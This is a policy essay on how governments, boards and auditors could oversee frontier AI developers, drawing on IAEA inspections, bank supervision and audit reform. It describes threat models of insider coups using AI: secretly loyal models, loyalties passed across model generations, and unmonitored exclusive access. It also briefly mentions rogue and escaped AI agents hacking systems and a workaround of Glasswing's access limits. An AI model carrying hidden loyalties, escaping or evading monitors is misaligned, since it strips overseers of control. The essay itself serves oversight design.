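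One study's main example is the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which checks that countries don't divert nuclear material to weapons. The study found that states shared more intelligence with the agency after it improved its protection of that intelligence, and that the number of suspected nuclear facilities fell. Much else changed in the same period, including the end of the Cold War, so better secrecy may explain only part of these changes.

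Withholding evidence can hinder an inspection. In September 2007 Israel bombed a building in Syria that it believed to be a secret reactor. The US did not give the IAEA its intelligence about the site until April 2008. By the time inspectors arrived that June, Syria had cleared the rubble and put up a new building. A government that learned from a spy that a foreign developer had lost control of a model would also have to decide whether to share what it knew. It might tell an international body that could question the developer without revealing the source.

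Carnegie and Carson also warn that states with good intelligence services gain influence over the body, since they choose what it hears about and whom it investigates. An AI inspectorate that relied on American intelligence could end up investigating Chinese developers far more often than American ones.

Most countries have promised never to make nuclear weapons, and they must let the IAEA verify this. Each declares its nuclear material, and inspectors measure it, seal containers and check cameras. In 1991 inspectors discovered that Iraq had run a large secret programme alongside the sites it had declared. The IAEA responded in 1997 with a model Additional Protocol, a voluntary agreement that lets inspectors visit undeclared places.

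Under the Protocol, a country can ask for managed access to protect commercial secrets or information that would help someone else make a weapon. It might cover equipment, switch off screens or steer inspectors around a sensitive room. But it must still let inspectors do what is needed to give credible assurance that nothing is hidden there.

Brazil's enrichment plant at Resende is an example of such a compromise. Brazil has never signed the Additional Protocol, but the same problem arose under its ordinary inspections. In 2004 it put panels around its centrifuges, the machines that enrich uranium, and said the design was a commercial secret. Inspectors wanted to be sure that nobody could siphon off uranium behind the panels. After months of argument, the two sides agreed that inspectors could see more of the pipes and connections while the centrifuges stayed hidden. The inspectors didn't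 have to see how the centrifuges worked to know what went in and what came out.

Anthropic's arrangement with METR is similar, since METR sees records of risks and incidents but not model architecture. An international inspector could likewise read a developer's monitoring logs without seeing the training code. The method is less reliable for AI because an inspector mostly reads records, which the developer could alter or leave incomplete, whereas a nuclear inspector can weigh uranium and send a sample to a laboratory.

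The IAEA has also failed to protect its own confidential documents. In 2022 the Wall Street Journal reported that Iran had obtained some of them nearly two decades earlier and used them to prepare answers for inspectors. In May 2025 the agency told its board that it had conclusive evidence that Iran had collected and analysed its confidential papers. Iran wanted to know what the inspectors were thinking. A developer with something to hide would find an AI inspectorate's list of suspicions just as useful, so the inspectorate would have to protect its questions as carefully as it protects developers' files.

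A country can also reject individual inspectors. In September 2023 Iran barred several of the most experienced inspectors working there, about a third of the core group, according to the agency's head. The rules allowed this because an inspector might be a spy, but they also let a state remove the people most likely to find something.

### Three designs compared

Governments could build on existing arrangements in three main ways. In bilateral testing, each government examines models under its own agreement with the developer, as UK AISI does. A pooled inspectorate would be one international body, with staff from many countries, that examines developers on behalf of all its members. Under shared conclusions, each government would oversee its own developers and share its findings, but not the evidence, with the others.

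Bilateral testing already works for misuse, where British testers have prompted fixes, and each additional government can bring its own test questions and expertise. But every tester also gets access to the model's capabilities, which is the most dangerous thing to give many parties when the model is good at hacking. The host government or the developer can also withdraw that access, and most of the countries that a rogue agent might attack have no testing institute.

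Sharing with several national governments is less effective against misalignment. Testers can provoke bad behaviour in a finished model, as UK AISI did with GPT-6 Astra, but the public accounts of its agreements include no right to training records or information about internal deployment. Foreign testers would also rarely find out who inside a company commands its models.

A pooled inspectorate could investigate misalignment in more depth, because developers would have to open their training records and monitoring logs only once. The AI Office, which supervises developers of general-purpose models on behalf of 27 countries, is a small-scale example. A larger body would need a treaty, and a rival's spy could join its staff. Its errors would also affect every member at once. To match three independent testers who each catch 30% of problems, a single inspectorate would have to catch about 66%.

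An oversight body shared by several governments might be too slow to deal with misuse. If a model finds thousands of software flaws, they need to be patched within days, and inspectors from countries that distrust one another would take longer than that to agree on who may see the list of flaws. A joint body created by treaty would probably also have to exclude classified military use from its inspections, and that is where officials planning a power grab could hide most easily.

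Sharing only conclusions carries the least risk of leaks and suits rival governments best. The IAEA, for example, tells its members each year whether it believes a country's nuclear material has stayed in peaceful use, but keeps the detailed inspection data confidential. Similarly, the host government could report that an AI model can attack a power grid without human help, or that an agent has escaped, but not disclose how it knows.

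The weakness is that everyone has to trust the government that draws the conclusion. A government could rely less on that trust by testing a foreign developer's model with private questions in a secure enclave, as Singapore's AI Safety Institute did with a Google model. It would still have to confirm that the developer had loaded the real model, and the test cannot reveal whether anyone has left an incident out of a report.

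| Design | Misalignment | Misuse | Insider power grab | Leak risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bilateral testing | Fair: can provoke bad behaviour, but seldom sees training or internal use | Good: independent attempts to beat safeguards | Poor: shows what a model can do, not who controls it | Rises with each government that can use the model |
| Pooled inspectorate | Good, if it can read training records and logs | Fair: consistent, but probably slow | Fair: hard for one government to capture, but likely to be kept away from military use | One main target, with staff from many countries |
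| Shared conclusions | Fair for incidents, weak for causes | Good for warnings, weak for testing safeguards | Very poor if the host government is involved | Lowest |

Combining two of these approaches is probably the sensible choice for the next few years. Close allies would test one another's models, and every government would warn any country, friendly or not, whose systems an agent had entered. Neither step needs a treaty. The duty to warn is more urgent because it would help countries without testers, and because a rival can use a warning without believing the sender. A pooled inspectorate makes more sense if governments ever agree to limit AI development, since each would then need proof that the others were complying.

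A foreign government that discovered a planned power grab would also have to decide whom to tell. Suppose British testers learned that an American official was secretly using a model without safeguards. They would normally raise it with the US agency they work with, which might answer to that official. No current arrangement gives them a route to Congress or an American court.

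## Whether overseers can stop an insider power grab

Foreign testers who uncovered a planned power grab would have nobody obvious to tell. Directors, state officials and auditors in the developer's own country have more options, but they would need to see the right records in time to act. Which records matter depends on how the plotters use AI.

### Three routes to a coup

In an April 2025 report, Forethought describes three routes to an insider power grab: AI that is openly loyal to one leader, loyalties hidden inside a model, and exclusive access to strong capabilities. All three need AI much stronger than the systems available then. There is no public evidence that anyone at a frontier developer has tried any of them.

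Rulers have always needed soldiers and officials to carry out their orders, and those people can refuse. According to Forethought's *Policy ideas to ensure responsible government deployment of AI*, several South Korean commanders refused orders during a constitutional crisis in 2024, which probably prevented something worse. AI systems might have obeyed those orders.

Building such systems could look legitimate. A president could cite his role as commander-in-chief to request combat robots trained to follow both the law and his orders. If nobody specified which takes priority when they conflict, the robots might carry out an illegal order. Overseers who read the model's specification, the contract with the developer and the list of who commands which robots would see the problem. Legislators, procurement officials or a court could then object before the army deployed the robots, though this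 would be harder during a war. An objection would be much less effective after deployment.

Hidden loyalties in AI systems are harder to find. A chief executive could order the company's in-house AI to train the next generation to be secretly loyal to him, and each generation could pass the loyalty on until a military bought a model that had it. Forethought thinks this would be very difficult to hide today, because it takes a lot of technical work by people who might reveal it. It becomes easier once AI does the research.

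Evidence of a secret loyalty would be in the training data, the code and the record of changes to it. Forethought also suggests taking a digital fingerprint of a model's weights straight after training and storing it in several places. A later check would reveal any tampering since then, but not a loyalty trained in earlier. Only a technical auditor with full access could act in time, and only by starting early. By the time an army tests a model before buying it, disloyal systems inside the developer may have done a great deal to help that model pass.

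Exclusive access to the strongest model could arise faster than other means of seizing power. Executives might demand to use the model unmonitored to save time or reduce legal risk, and heads of state might cite national security. A few people could then use it to hack military systems, design weapons without relying on workers who might report them, or plan more effectively than their political opponents. Access lists, usage logs and records of computing power would show who had the model. An account takes minutes to create, so a useful overseer would see the logs within days, as the company's security staff or a board committee could. A regulator that receives quarterly summaries could learn of the access far too late.

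### What OpenAI's directors say they were not told

OpenAI began in 2015 as a nonprofit. When it set up a for-profit arm in 2019, the nonprofit's board kept control, including the power to dismiss the chief executive. In November 2023 the board dismissed Sam Altman, saying that he "was not consistently candid in his communications with the board", according to Dupré's *Under Threat of Perjury* (2026).

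Helen Toner, one of the directors who voted to remove Sam Altman, said in a 2024 podcast interview that the board had learned of ChatGPT's launch from Twitter, that Altman had not told it he owned OpenAI's startup fund, and that he had repeatedly given it inaccurate information about the company's safety processes. Khaleej Times' *In OpenAI trial, former technology chief says Altman sowed 'chaos'* (2026) reports that Shivon Zilis, an earlier director, testified in 2026 that the board had "voiced extreme concern" about the release of ChatGPT "without any semblance of board communication".

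Senior staff described similar problems. Mira Murati, then the chief technology officer, testified that Altman had wrongly told her the company's lawyers had cleared a new model to skip an internal safety review. Ilya Sutskever, the chief scientist and a director, spent about a year gathering evidence against Altman. The resulting document was 52 pages long, according to Reuters' *Gathered proof of Altman's dishonesty for a year*.

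Much of this testimony comes from a lawsuit by Elon Musk, who owns a competitor. Zilis works for one of his companies and has four children with him. *There was a 'morale boost' when Elon Musk left OpenAI* (Gold and Delouya, 2026) reports that Altman mostly answered such accusations in court by asking to see the specific testimony or saying he was not aware of them. A law firm that reviewed Altman's dismissal for OpenAI attributed it to a breakdown in trust and concluded that his conduct did not require the board to remove him.

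Nobody has shown that Altman was trying to seize power, but the episode is relevant because OpenAI's board had full legal authority over him and still could not control him. Nearly all of OpenAI's employees threatened to leave for Microsoft, and the board agreed to Altman's return four days after dismissing him. Sutskever feared the company would collapse and voted to reinstate him. Murati had complained to the board about Altman's management, yet she was the first to sign the staff letter demanding his return, according to 凤凰网's *因“缺乏信任”被罢免的CEO，如何重返董事会？* (2026). Most of the directors who had removed him later left the board.

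So the directors lacked allies as well as information. Murati had pressed them for a fuller justification, and staff who had seen some of Sutskever's evidence might have been slower to side with Altman. Employees' ability to quit protected the chief executive in 2023, but in a real power grab it could stop him, unless AI had already taken over their work.

### What the attorneys general gained in 2025

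OpenAI needed the attorneys general of Delaware, where it is incorporated, and California, where it is based, to let its October 2025 restructuring go ahead, and both obtained promises in return. The nonprofit still appoints and removes the directors of the new company, a public benefit corporation with a legal duty to a wider mission. On safety and security, those directors may consider only the mission, not shareholders' profits.

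OpenAI's nonprofit keeps a Safety and Security Committee, which can halt a release even when OpenAI's own risk thresholds would allow it. The committee's chair may not be a director of the company but can attend all its board meetings and receives everything that directors regularly receive, according to the Delaware Department of Justice's *AG Jennings completes review of OpenAI recapitalization* (2025).

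California gained some direct access to OpenAI. Under a memorandum that OpenAI signed with the California Attorney General (2025), the nonprofit must give the attorney general's office 21 days' notice before it agrees to a change of control, a change of mission or the loss of its right to appoint directors. Senior executives must be available to meet the office every quarter. The office can also hire experts, at the nonprofit's expense, to review the changes that require notice.

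Page Hedley, a former OpenAI employee who had urged the attorneys general to block the restructuring, called the safety committee's power and the mission-only rule "silver linings", according to Obsolete's *The End of OpenAI’s Nonprofit Era*. Robert Weissman of the consumer group Public Citizen called the nonprofit's control "illusory" because he saw no sign that it had ever made the business follow its values, according to The Philadelphia Inquirer (2025).

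The promises would help most against someone who tried to take over OpenAI by changing its legal structure, and much less against an executive who used the models instead. The committee's chair sees what the directors see, so a chief executive who misled the directors would mislead the chair too. The nonprofit needs only two directors who do not also sit on the company's board, so the others may be supervising themselves. The committee's power to halt a release would not stop someone who wanted to keep a model to himself. The committee also has a right of approval over the company's actions on safety and security. This might cover internal use, but the memorandum doesn't mention it.

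The attorney general's paid experts can examine a change of control but not usage logs. The quarterly meetings did not give Bonta the details he wanted about the Hugging Face attack either, and he sued four months after the attack. Florida's attorney general, James Uthmeier, tried to act earlier in the process by asking a court to stop OpenAI from continuing frontier work without third-party oversight, according to Tom's Hardware's *California subpoenas OpenAI over rogue AI agents conducting hacking attacks*.

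### What a board needs

In the White House accord, each company promised to name "an independent committee of the board of directors". The committee is to receive reports from the teams that run the company's controls and from internal and external auditors, and to make sure the company fixes any problems. The Western Journal's *White House Releases 4-Point AI Accord Signed by Trump and Industry Leaders* (2026) reproduces the wording.

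Direct reports are better than hearing everything from the chief executive. But the controls in the accord concern cybersecurity, biological and chemical threats, and models that hack systems in unintended ways. If a chief executive approved his own private use of the strongest model, those controls could all be working as intended. The committee's independence is also doubtful at a company with a controlling shareholder. Mark Zuckerberg holds most of the votes at Meta, so he can replace its directors. Anthropic has tried to avoid this problem by letting a trust, whose members have no financial stake in the company, choose a majority of its board.

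To catch an insider, a committee would need the access lists and usage logs themselves, in a form that executives can't edit. It would also need a few engineers of its own to read them, with a budget that the chief executive can't cut. It would need alerts between meetings because, if it learned of new accounts only at quarterly meetings, it would hear about each one six or seven weeks late on average.

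Suppose a chief executive asks the security team for a version of the newest model without safeguards and tells them to leave his sessions out of the logs. Forethought suggests requiring several people's permission for such access. If one of them had to be a committee member, the board would learn of the request. The committee's engineers could ask what the model was for and how much computing power it would use. If the answers were unsatisfactory, the committee could refuse the request or suspend the executive's account. Neither step would put the company at risk the way Altman's dismissal did.

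The committee should also be able to send its evidence to someone outside the company, such as an attorney general or a legislative committee, without the executives' consent. Otherwise directors must either dismiss the founder or do nothing, and they will usually do nothing. Even with that power, the committee can't detect a hidden loyalty trained into a model unless auditors look for it, and it has no authority over an official who uses the model in government.

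### When the government is the one grabbing power

If a president or a group of officials is behind the power grab, a single state overseer is no check, since the plotters would be reading the reports. Other bodies may know something about the plot, but most could do little to stop it. Forethought's *Policy ideas* points out that government contracts often forbid AI companies to keep data on how officials use their models. Military and intelligence work is usually secret, and legislators often lack access and technical staff.

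Foreign governments might learn what a model can do by testing it, but they would rarely see how another country's officials used it. They could protest publicly or withhold chipmaking equipment, which would take months or years to have much effect. Private auditors might see more, but a government could classify their findings or threaten the developer that let them in, and the auditors could only warn people. State attorneys general don't answer to the president and can go to court, but they have no access to classified work.

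The force to stop an insider power grab would have to come from other parts of the same state: legislators, judges and officials who refuse illegal orders. They need evidence to act, so Forethought wants the US government to log its use of AI and treat the logs as official records. Software would automatically report suspicious activity to a congressional committee or to the court that oversees intelligence surveillance. Forethought also wants national security staff to be free to report wrongdoing to Congress, and the Government Accountability Office, which audits for Congress, to have more capacity.

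Congress could put these rules in the defence and intelligence bills it has to pass every year. The US rules on autonomous weapons are currently in a Defense Department directive, which the department could withdraw at any time.

A determined president could order officials to switch the logs off. The developer could help by keeping an encrypted copy that only a court could open, but the contracts that forbid companies to keep data would have to change first. A gap in the logs would itself be a warning if someone outside the executive branch was watching for it.

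Forethought also recommends that governments buy military AI from several developers and split command of it among many officers, so that no one person controls enough of it to stage a coup. A few battalions have sometimes been enough for a coup when the plotters could keep other forces from intervening. These measures limit what a leader can do even if the overseers notice nothing, so they are probably more dependable than disclosure when the government itself is under suspicion.

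### Project Glasswing as a test

In spring 2026 Anthropic decided that Claude Mythos Preview's hacking ability made it too dangerous to release to the public. Through Project Glasswing it gave the model to selected organisations, including Apple, Amazon's cloud business, Google and JPMorgan Chase, so they could find and fix flaws in important software. *How should we update on AI-enabled coups post-Mythos?*, an essay on the LessWrong forum, treats the project as both a useful precedent and a warning.

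The case for restricting the model is that attackers would otherwise have had it before defenders could patch their systems. The essay predicts that competitors, and eventually open models, will match Mythos, so even a short head start for defenders is valuable. The head start also makes a coup by hacking harder, because it leaves fewer flaws to exploit. A year earlier, Forethought had recommended nearly the same approach, with hacking capabilities going first to people who secure critical systems and more widely later.

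The argument against this is that Anthropic alone decided whose systems were important enough to protect and whom to trust, without agreed rules and without answering to voters. Countries whose organisations it left out depended on an American company's judgement for their defence. People plotting a power grab would also know whom to pressure, bribe or infiltrate.

One commenter on the essay argued that the danger grows the longer a company holds such a model alone. The commenter expected the company to come under the control of someone with political power or ambitions, to seek power itself, or to lose its advantage when others caught up. Google's flaw-hunting team normally publishes what it finds after 90 days, and the commenter wanted a similar deadline. Without one, partners could stockpile or sell flaws, and an Anthropic employee might do the same without anyone noticing.

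Nobody has linked Glasswing to an attempt to gain power, and the same commenter thought that software flaws rarely decide such attempts. Several organisations had the model, which is safer than only one having it. But Forethought also wanted several parties to monitor defensive use, to check that people were patching flaws instead of exploiting them, and Glasswing's critics could not tell whether anyone was doing this monitoring. A group of enthusiasts also got around the restriction by using a contractor's access to the model.

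In June the US Commerce Department took over from Anthropic the decision about who could use the company's strongest models. This is little improvement if the insiders who might seize power are government officials. But the public learned more about the models' dangers from the dispute between the company and the department than it would have if either had decided quietly.

### Limiting misuse without concentrating power

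Each additional user of a dangerous model might misuse it or let someone steal it. But if only one group has the model, nobody else can match what that group does with it. Forethought therefore proposes sharing each kind of capability to a different degree.

| Capability | Who should have it, according to Forethought | Danger if too few have it | Danger if too many have it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weapons research | Not widely shared; several government bodies oversee it | A secret private or presidential army | Terrorists and hostile states build weapons |
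| Hacking | Defenders of critical systems first, then more people | A small group takes over military systems | Criminals attack before defenders have patched |
| AI research | Employees and auditors | Hidden loyalties that nobody else can detect | Less careful developers build stronger models |
| Political and military strategy | Widely shared; if that is unsafe, employees, directors, auditors, all parties and foreign governments | One side outplans all its opponents | More manipulation and disruption |

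The two aims conflict much less over sharing information than over sharing access to the models. Suppose each holder of a hacking model has an independent 1% chance per year of misusing or losing it. The yearly risk is then 1% with one holder, about 10% with ten and about 39% with fifty. Fifty people who could only read the logs of one holder's use would add none of that risk, because they can't hack anything with a log. They could leak the logs, but a list of users and computing budgets is much less useful to a criminal than the model. For hacking, a sensible compromise is to let few people use the model and many more see who is using it.

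Giving overseers records isn't enough for every purpose. Auditors looking for hidden loyalties may need AI about as strong as the developer's own, so they would need access to the model as well as the records. Records also can't help a president's opponents if only the president has an AI that gives excellent strategic advice. Wide access to AI for strategic advice is probably worth some additional misuse.

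### Overseers as a new concentration of power

A watchdog with deep access to AI developers becomes powerful too. This is an objection to Bonta's view, given in an interview reported in TheWrap's *Rob Bonta*, that "the more watchdogs, the better." An evaluator working inside several developers would know more about the whole industry than any chief executive. An official who could halt any training run could demand favours for not doing so. Plotters who found the companies too well guarded might try to recruit an overseer instead.

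One safeguard is to let overseers read logs and raise an alarm, but not run the models or direct the developer's staff, so that they could not easily stage a coup. An overseer with the power to halt a company's work could still threaten to use it to extort money. Requiring a second overseer to agree to any halt, and allowing a quick appeal to a court, would make such threats less credible.

Another reply is that overseers can watch each other. Each overseer's searches of a developer's records could go into a log that a different body reads, and appointments could expire after a few years. Similarly, Forethought wants legislators from all major parties to receive information, because rivals are unlikely to join the same plot. These checks are weaker if one person appoints all the overseers or they all depend on the same budget.

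These precautions make oversight slower and more expensive, and honest executives may resent them. Forethought thinks even powerful people have reason to accept some of them, because none can be sure who will be in a position to seize power. That argument is most persuasive while several companies are close rivals, since a company far ahead would have much less to fear from the others. Developers and governments should therefore agree on the rules before any company gets that far ahead.

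## Lessons from bank supervision and company audits

Governments wrote many of their rules for banks and company audits after collapses. Finance therefore offers several tests of what happens when more than one overseer watches the same company. Researchers can also compare decades of supervisors' judgements with the failures and losses that followed, which they cannot yet do for AI.

### Two bank supervisors taking turns

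A state-chartered bank in the United States answers to its state's banking department and to a federal agency, either the Federal Reserve or the Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation (FDIC), which insures deposits. Examiners visit the bank, review its loans and give it a CAMELS rating from 1 (sound) to 5 (in need of immediate attention). A poor rating raises the bank's insurance premiums and can block a merger.

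A 1994 law, meant to reduce paperwork, let state and federal supervisors take turns examining a bank instead of both examining it each time. Most smaller, healthy banks then alternated between state and federal examinations, 12 or 18 months apart, and could not choose whose turn it was. Agarwal, Lucca and colleagues (2013) used this rotation in *Inconsistent Regulators* to compare how state and federal examiners rated the same banks between 1996 and 2010.

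| Banks | Downgrades by federal examiners | Downgrades by state examiners | Upgrades by federal examiners | Upgrades by state examiners |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Supervised by the Federal Reserve and a state | 73% | 27% | 35% | 65% |
| Supervised by the FDIC and a state | 60% | 40% | 46% | 54% |
| All | 62% | 38% | 45% | 55% |

Federal examiners were stricter on every part of the rating, most of all on management quality, where examiners have the most discretion. Banks also adjusted some of their figures in the six months before a federal visit.

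State examiners seem to have been lenient mainly because they cared about local jobs and lending. When a state's unemployment rose by one standard deviation, the gap between its ratings and the federal ones grew by about half. States that spent more on training were closer to the federal standard. Agarwal and colleagues found no sign that examiners were lenient in the hope of a job in banking, and states whose examiners more often moved into finance were stricter.

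Agarwal and colleagues doubt that rotating bank examinations between state and federal examiners can be defended on the grounds that a quick state check between thorough federal ones saves money, or that a friendly examiner learns things a tough one can't. State examiners often reversed federal downgrades, and they were most lenient when the local economy was weak and banks most needed scrutiny. The ratings of banks that moved from joint to alternating examinations also improved relative to those of similar banks whose supervision had not changed.

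States with lenient regulators had more bank failures, but this doesn't prove that leniency caused them. The abstract of the published 2014 version of *Inconsistent Regulators* concludes only that inconsistency "may" make regulation less effective, which is more cautious than the earlier draft.

*Supervising Failing Banks* (Correia, Luck and Verner, 2025) offers stronger evidence on the effects of strictness. It uses the same rotation to study banks that happened to get a stricter examiner early in the 2008 financial crisis. These banks were 3.2 percentage points more likely to fail, compared with an average failure rate of 3.4%. When they failed, they closed about a year sooner and cost the insurance fund about 9% less relative to their assets. But the stricter supervision also reduced lending.

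The rotation replaced the stricter overseer half the time, so it is weak evidence against adding a lenient overseer to a strict one. For AI, the danger is letting one overseer's work substitute for another's. If California accepted a weak federal standard in place of its own incident rules, for example, developers would be supervised less. A government that depends on AI companies for growth or military systems may be lenient for the same reason state examiners were.

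AI overseers have no equivalent of the CAMELS scale, so a similar study would be difficult. Two evaluators who reach different conclusions about a model may have asked different questions. Without a record of past failures, nobody could tell which evaluator was too lenient.

### Switching to a friendlier supervisor

Banks can also change supervisors by switching between a state and a national charter. *The Effects of Bank Charter Switching on Supervisory Ratings* (Rezende, 2014) found that switching in either direction improved a bank's rating. Among national banks with a mediocre rating of 3, about a third of those that stayed got an upgrade at the next examination, compared with roughly two thirds of those that switched.

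Healthier banks might be more likely to switch, so Rezende also used differences in supervisors' fees, which lead some banks to switch for reasons unrelated to their health, and still found the effect. Banks that had switched also failed more often than others with the same rating, which suggests that their new supervisors had been too generous.

The effect appeared in both directions, so it can't come only from one supervisor being more lenient than the other. Rezende's findings are consistent with supervisors competing for banks, and the fees banks pay, by treating newcomers leniently. Colonial Bank changed supervisors three times and returned to a state charter in 2008 while its national supervisor was preparing to downgrade it. The bank failed in 2009.

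An AI developer cannot change its host government as easily as a bank can change its supervisor, but it can change its auditor. Neither Illinois's law nor the White House accord prevents this. Under guidance from 2009, a bank's new supervisor should consult the old one before accepting a troubled bank, and the bank should keep its existing rating. An American listed company that changes auditors must disclose recent disagreements with the old one. AI developers could disclose such disagreements too, and the new auditor could read the old one's findings before starting work.

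### How BCCI kept anyone from seeing the whole bank

Agha Hasan Abedi founded the Bank of Credit and Commerce International (BCCI) in 1972. He split its business between a bank in Luxembourg and one in the Cayman Islands, both under a Luxembourg holding company, while managers ran much of it from London. The accounting firms Price Waterhouse and Ernst & Whinney shared the audits for about 15 years, and neither had the right to audit the whole group. In 1982 the Bank of England tried to become BCCI's supervisor by having it incorporate in Britain, but Abedi refused, according to the journalist Blackhurst.

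The bank BCCI left deposits out of its books, invented loans and got large customers to send its auditors false confirmations. When Price Waterhouse found huge losses in 1985, it accepted BCCI's explanation that they came from commodities trading. Price Waterhouse took over the audit of the whole group in 1987, and supervisors from several countries soon began meeting to discuss BCCI. According to *The Regulators*, a chapter of a US Senate report, the Bank of England still did little to investigate until the auditors warned it of fraud in early 1990.

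Even then nobody told the public. In April 1990 the Bank of England, Price Waterhouse, BCCI and the government of Abu Dhabi, a major shareholder, agreed to reorganise the bank, and Price Waterhouse certified BCCI's accounts. The Senate investigators concluded that the deal let the fraud continue for another 15 months, The Independent reported. The Bank of England and other supervisors closed BCCI in July 1991. Lord Justice Bingham, who led the British inquiry, found that the Bank of England had relied on the auditors "to an excessive extent", according to The Independent.

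Dividing the audits helped BCCI hide its fraud in the early years, but it cannot explain why the fraud stayed hidden in the last year, when the main overseers knew about it and chose to keep quiet. Price Waterhouse's British firm also knew that BCCI had broken American banking law, but told neither its American affiliate nor any US regulator.

OpenAI's agreements with its four assessors resemble the early arrangement in that each assessor may examine only part of the company's work. At least one overseer needs the right to examine the whole developer and to tell the others when it finds something serious.

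The comparison has limits. BCCI could move money between subsidiaries, so properly checked combined accounts would have revealed the shortfall. A frontier developer keeps most of its secrets within one company, and no single document would cover its training, internal deployment and incidents.

### A lead supervisor and colleges

In response, the Basel Committee, in which bank supervisors from major economies agree on common standards, wrote new rules. The Basel Committee's *Minimum standards for the supervision of international banking groups* (1992) built on guidelines dating from 1975 and had four parts:

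1. A capable authority in the bank's home country supervises the whole group.
2. A bank needs consent from both its home country and the host country before it opens abroad.
3. The home supervisor can collect information from the bank's foreign offices.
4. A host country can restrict or exclude a bank if it thinks these conditions aren't met.

Members also promised, in the Basel Committee's words, to cooperate "on a best-efforts basis" on allegations of fraud. Critics thought this was too little. *Basle Committee minimum standards* (1992), a law journal article, argued that the rules left gaps that banks could use to avoid regulation. *International Banking*, a report by the US Congress's audit office, pointed out that cooperation between countries was still voluntary.

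Bank supervisors also work together in colleges, which are groups of officials from the countries where a bank operates. Governments greatly expanded the use of colleges after the 2008 crisis. The supervisor from the bank's home country usually chairs the college. A small core group sees the most sensitive information, and a larger group sees less. Written agreements govern how members protect what they receive.

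A supervisory college for an American AI developer might be chaired by US officials, with British testers and the EU's AI Office in a core group and other countries where the developer operates in a wider group. It would need few new institutions, and keeping the core group small would limit leaks. But the other members would depend heavily on what the chair shares, so they would need their own right to question the company in case American officials were protecting it. Supervisors had also been meeting about BCCI for some time before they closed it, so a college without a duty to act could simply divide responsibility among more supervisors.

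### Keeping examination reports secret

Banks let examiners read their most sensitive files partly because the law protects what examiners write. In the US, an examination report remains the agency's property even when the bank has a copy. The bank can't publish it, and it is exempt from the freedom of information law. Federal and state supervisors have shared examination results since the 1980s. A bank that gives its supervisor legally privileged documents can still withhold them from people who sue it. A similar rule would give AI developers facing lawsuits, such as OpenAI, less reason to hide documents from an overseer.

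Secrecy makes it hard for outsiders to tell whether supervisors did their job. The Federal Reserve published many of its records on Silicon Valley Bank in April 2023, the month after the bank failed. They showed that the bank had 31 unresolved supervisory warnings, about three times as many as similar banks had. An AI regulator could also be allowed to keep its reports confidential but required to publish them, with training methods removed, after a serious incident.

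Researchers can use confidential records to evaluate overseers. Both studies of the rotation used nonpublic examination data, and some of the researchers worked at the Federal Reserve's regional banks. An AI regulator could give a few cleared researchers similar access long before it had enough cases for a public report.

Bank supervisors sometimes leak confidential information. In 2014 a Goldman Sachs employee who had previously worked at the New York Fed obtained confidential documents from a former colleague there, and Goldman paid more than $80 million in penalties. AI overseers need tighter rules for handling training methods than bank examiners have for loan files, because a leaked method could help every competitor for months, while a leaked examination report mostly concerns one bank's condition at one time.

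### Two auditors for one company

France has required listed companies to have two auditors since 1966. The auditors come from different firms, divide the work, review each other's part and sign a single opinion on the whole company. This avoids BCCI's problem, and it should also make an auditor harder to capture. The International Federation of Accountants' *Joint Audit* notes that Denmark had a similar rule from 1930 to 2005.

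The evidence that a second auditor improves audit quality is weak. *Joint audit*, a literature review, found limited support for better audits and some support for higher costs. IFAC also calls the findings inconclusive. Most studies can't measure audit quality directly, so they use abnormal accruals as a proxy. These are the part of a company's reported profit that its cash flow and ordinary business don't explain, and large ones may mean that managers are manipulating profits.

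*Joint Audits* (2018), a study of the French market, found that dividing work more equally between the auditors lowered quality and raised fees. An unequal division is closer to having a single auditor, so this is evidence against the idea that two equal auditors are better than one. The cause may be difficulty coordinating, or free riding, where each auditor is less careful because it relies on the other.

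Because companies choose their auditors, a difference in quality between pairs of auditors may come from the companies themselves. *Assessing France's Joint Audit Requirement* (Richard, Francis and Vanstraelen, 2009) found that French companies with less family control and more widely spread ownership were more likely to hire one or two of the four biggest audit firms.

*Joint Audit in France* (2022), from the French audit regulator H3C, also defends the joint audit rule, arguing that it lets smaller firms gain experience with large clients, which increases competition. The British competition authority used France as a model when it proposed joint audits for most large companies, and critics replied that the authority had too little evidence.

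Competition among evaluators may be the best reason to apply France's two-auditor system to AI developers. Pairing METR with a newer evaluator could train people the field badly needs, but it would do much less to detect problems if one company hired both and gave them the same records. The French results come from ordinary accounts, where most errors are minor. They provide little evidence on whether a second auditor would help with a rare disaster or a chief executive's deliberate deception, the cases that matter most here.

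### What changed after Enron

Enron, an American energy company, went bankrupt in December 2001 after hiding its debts. In 2000 it had paid its auditor, Arthur Andersen, $25 million for the audit and $27 million for other work. Audit firms reviewed one another at the time, and about a month after the bankruptcy Deloitte, a competitor, gave Andersen a favourable review.

Congress responded with the Sarbanes-Oxley Act of 2002. A committee of independent directors now appoints, pays and supervises a listed company's auditor, a job that managers had often done. Auditors can't sell most consulting services to companies they audit, and the partner in charge of an audit must be replaced after five years. The Act also created the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB), which inspects audit firms every year if they audit more than 100 listed companies and at least every three years otherwise.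 The Securities and Exchange Commission appoints the board's members, and fees on listed companies and brokers fund it.

Companies still pay their own auditors. Congress did not adopt the central fund and random assignment that made auditors in Gujarat more honest. The White House accord also relies on a board committee, but it has no equivalent of the PCAOB, and nobody checks the evaluators' work. An inspector could read a sample of an evaluator's transcripts and notes to see whether they support its published conclusions. Accounting has rules for what a correct audit looks like, but AI has no accepted standard for a good safety assessment, so at first an inspector could do little more than this.

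Inspectors need supervision as well. In 2015 KPMG hired an employee of its regulator, the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board. He brought a confidential list of the KPMG audits that the board planned to inspect, and others at the board later leaked more. KPMG used the information to review those audits before the inspections. In 2019 it paid $50 million to settle charges over the leaks and over staff who had cheated on training exams. An AI developer that hired an evaluator's staff could likewise learn which records the evaluator planned to check.

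The PCAOB has also shown that a government can obtain inspections from a rival. For more than a decade, China refused to let it inspect audit firms in mainland China and Hong Kong. In 2020 Congress threatened to remove Chinese companies from American stock exchanges, and in 2022 the board reported that it had full access. Threatening to exclude AI developers from a market might similarly secure inspections of the models they sell there, but probably not of secret models that a government considers vital to its security.

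### Wirecard

The EU adopted comparable audit reforms in 2014. They restricted consulting by auditors, required companies to change audit firms periodically and strengthened public oversight of auditors. Wirecard, a German payments company, collapsed four years after the rules took effect. In June 2020 it admitted that €1.9 billion in its accounts, supposedly held by banks in the Philippines, probably did not exist.

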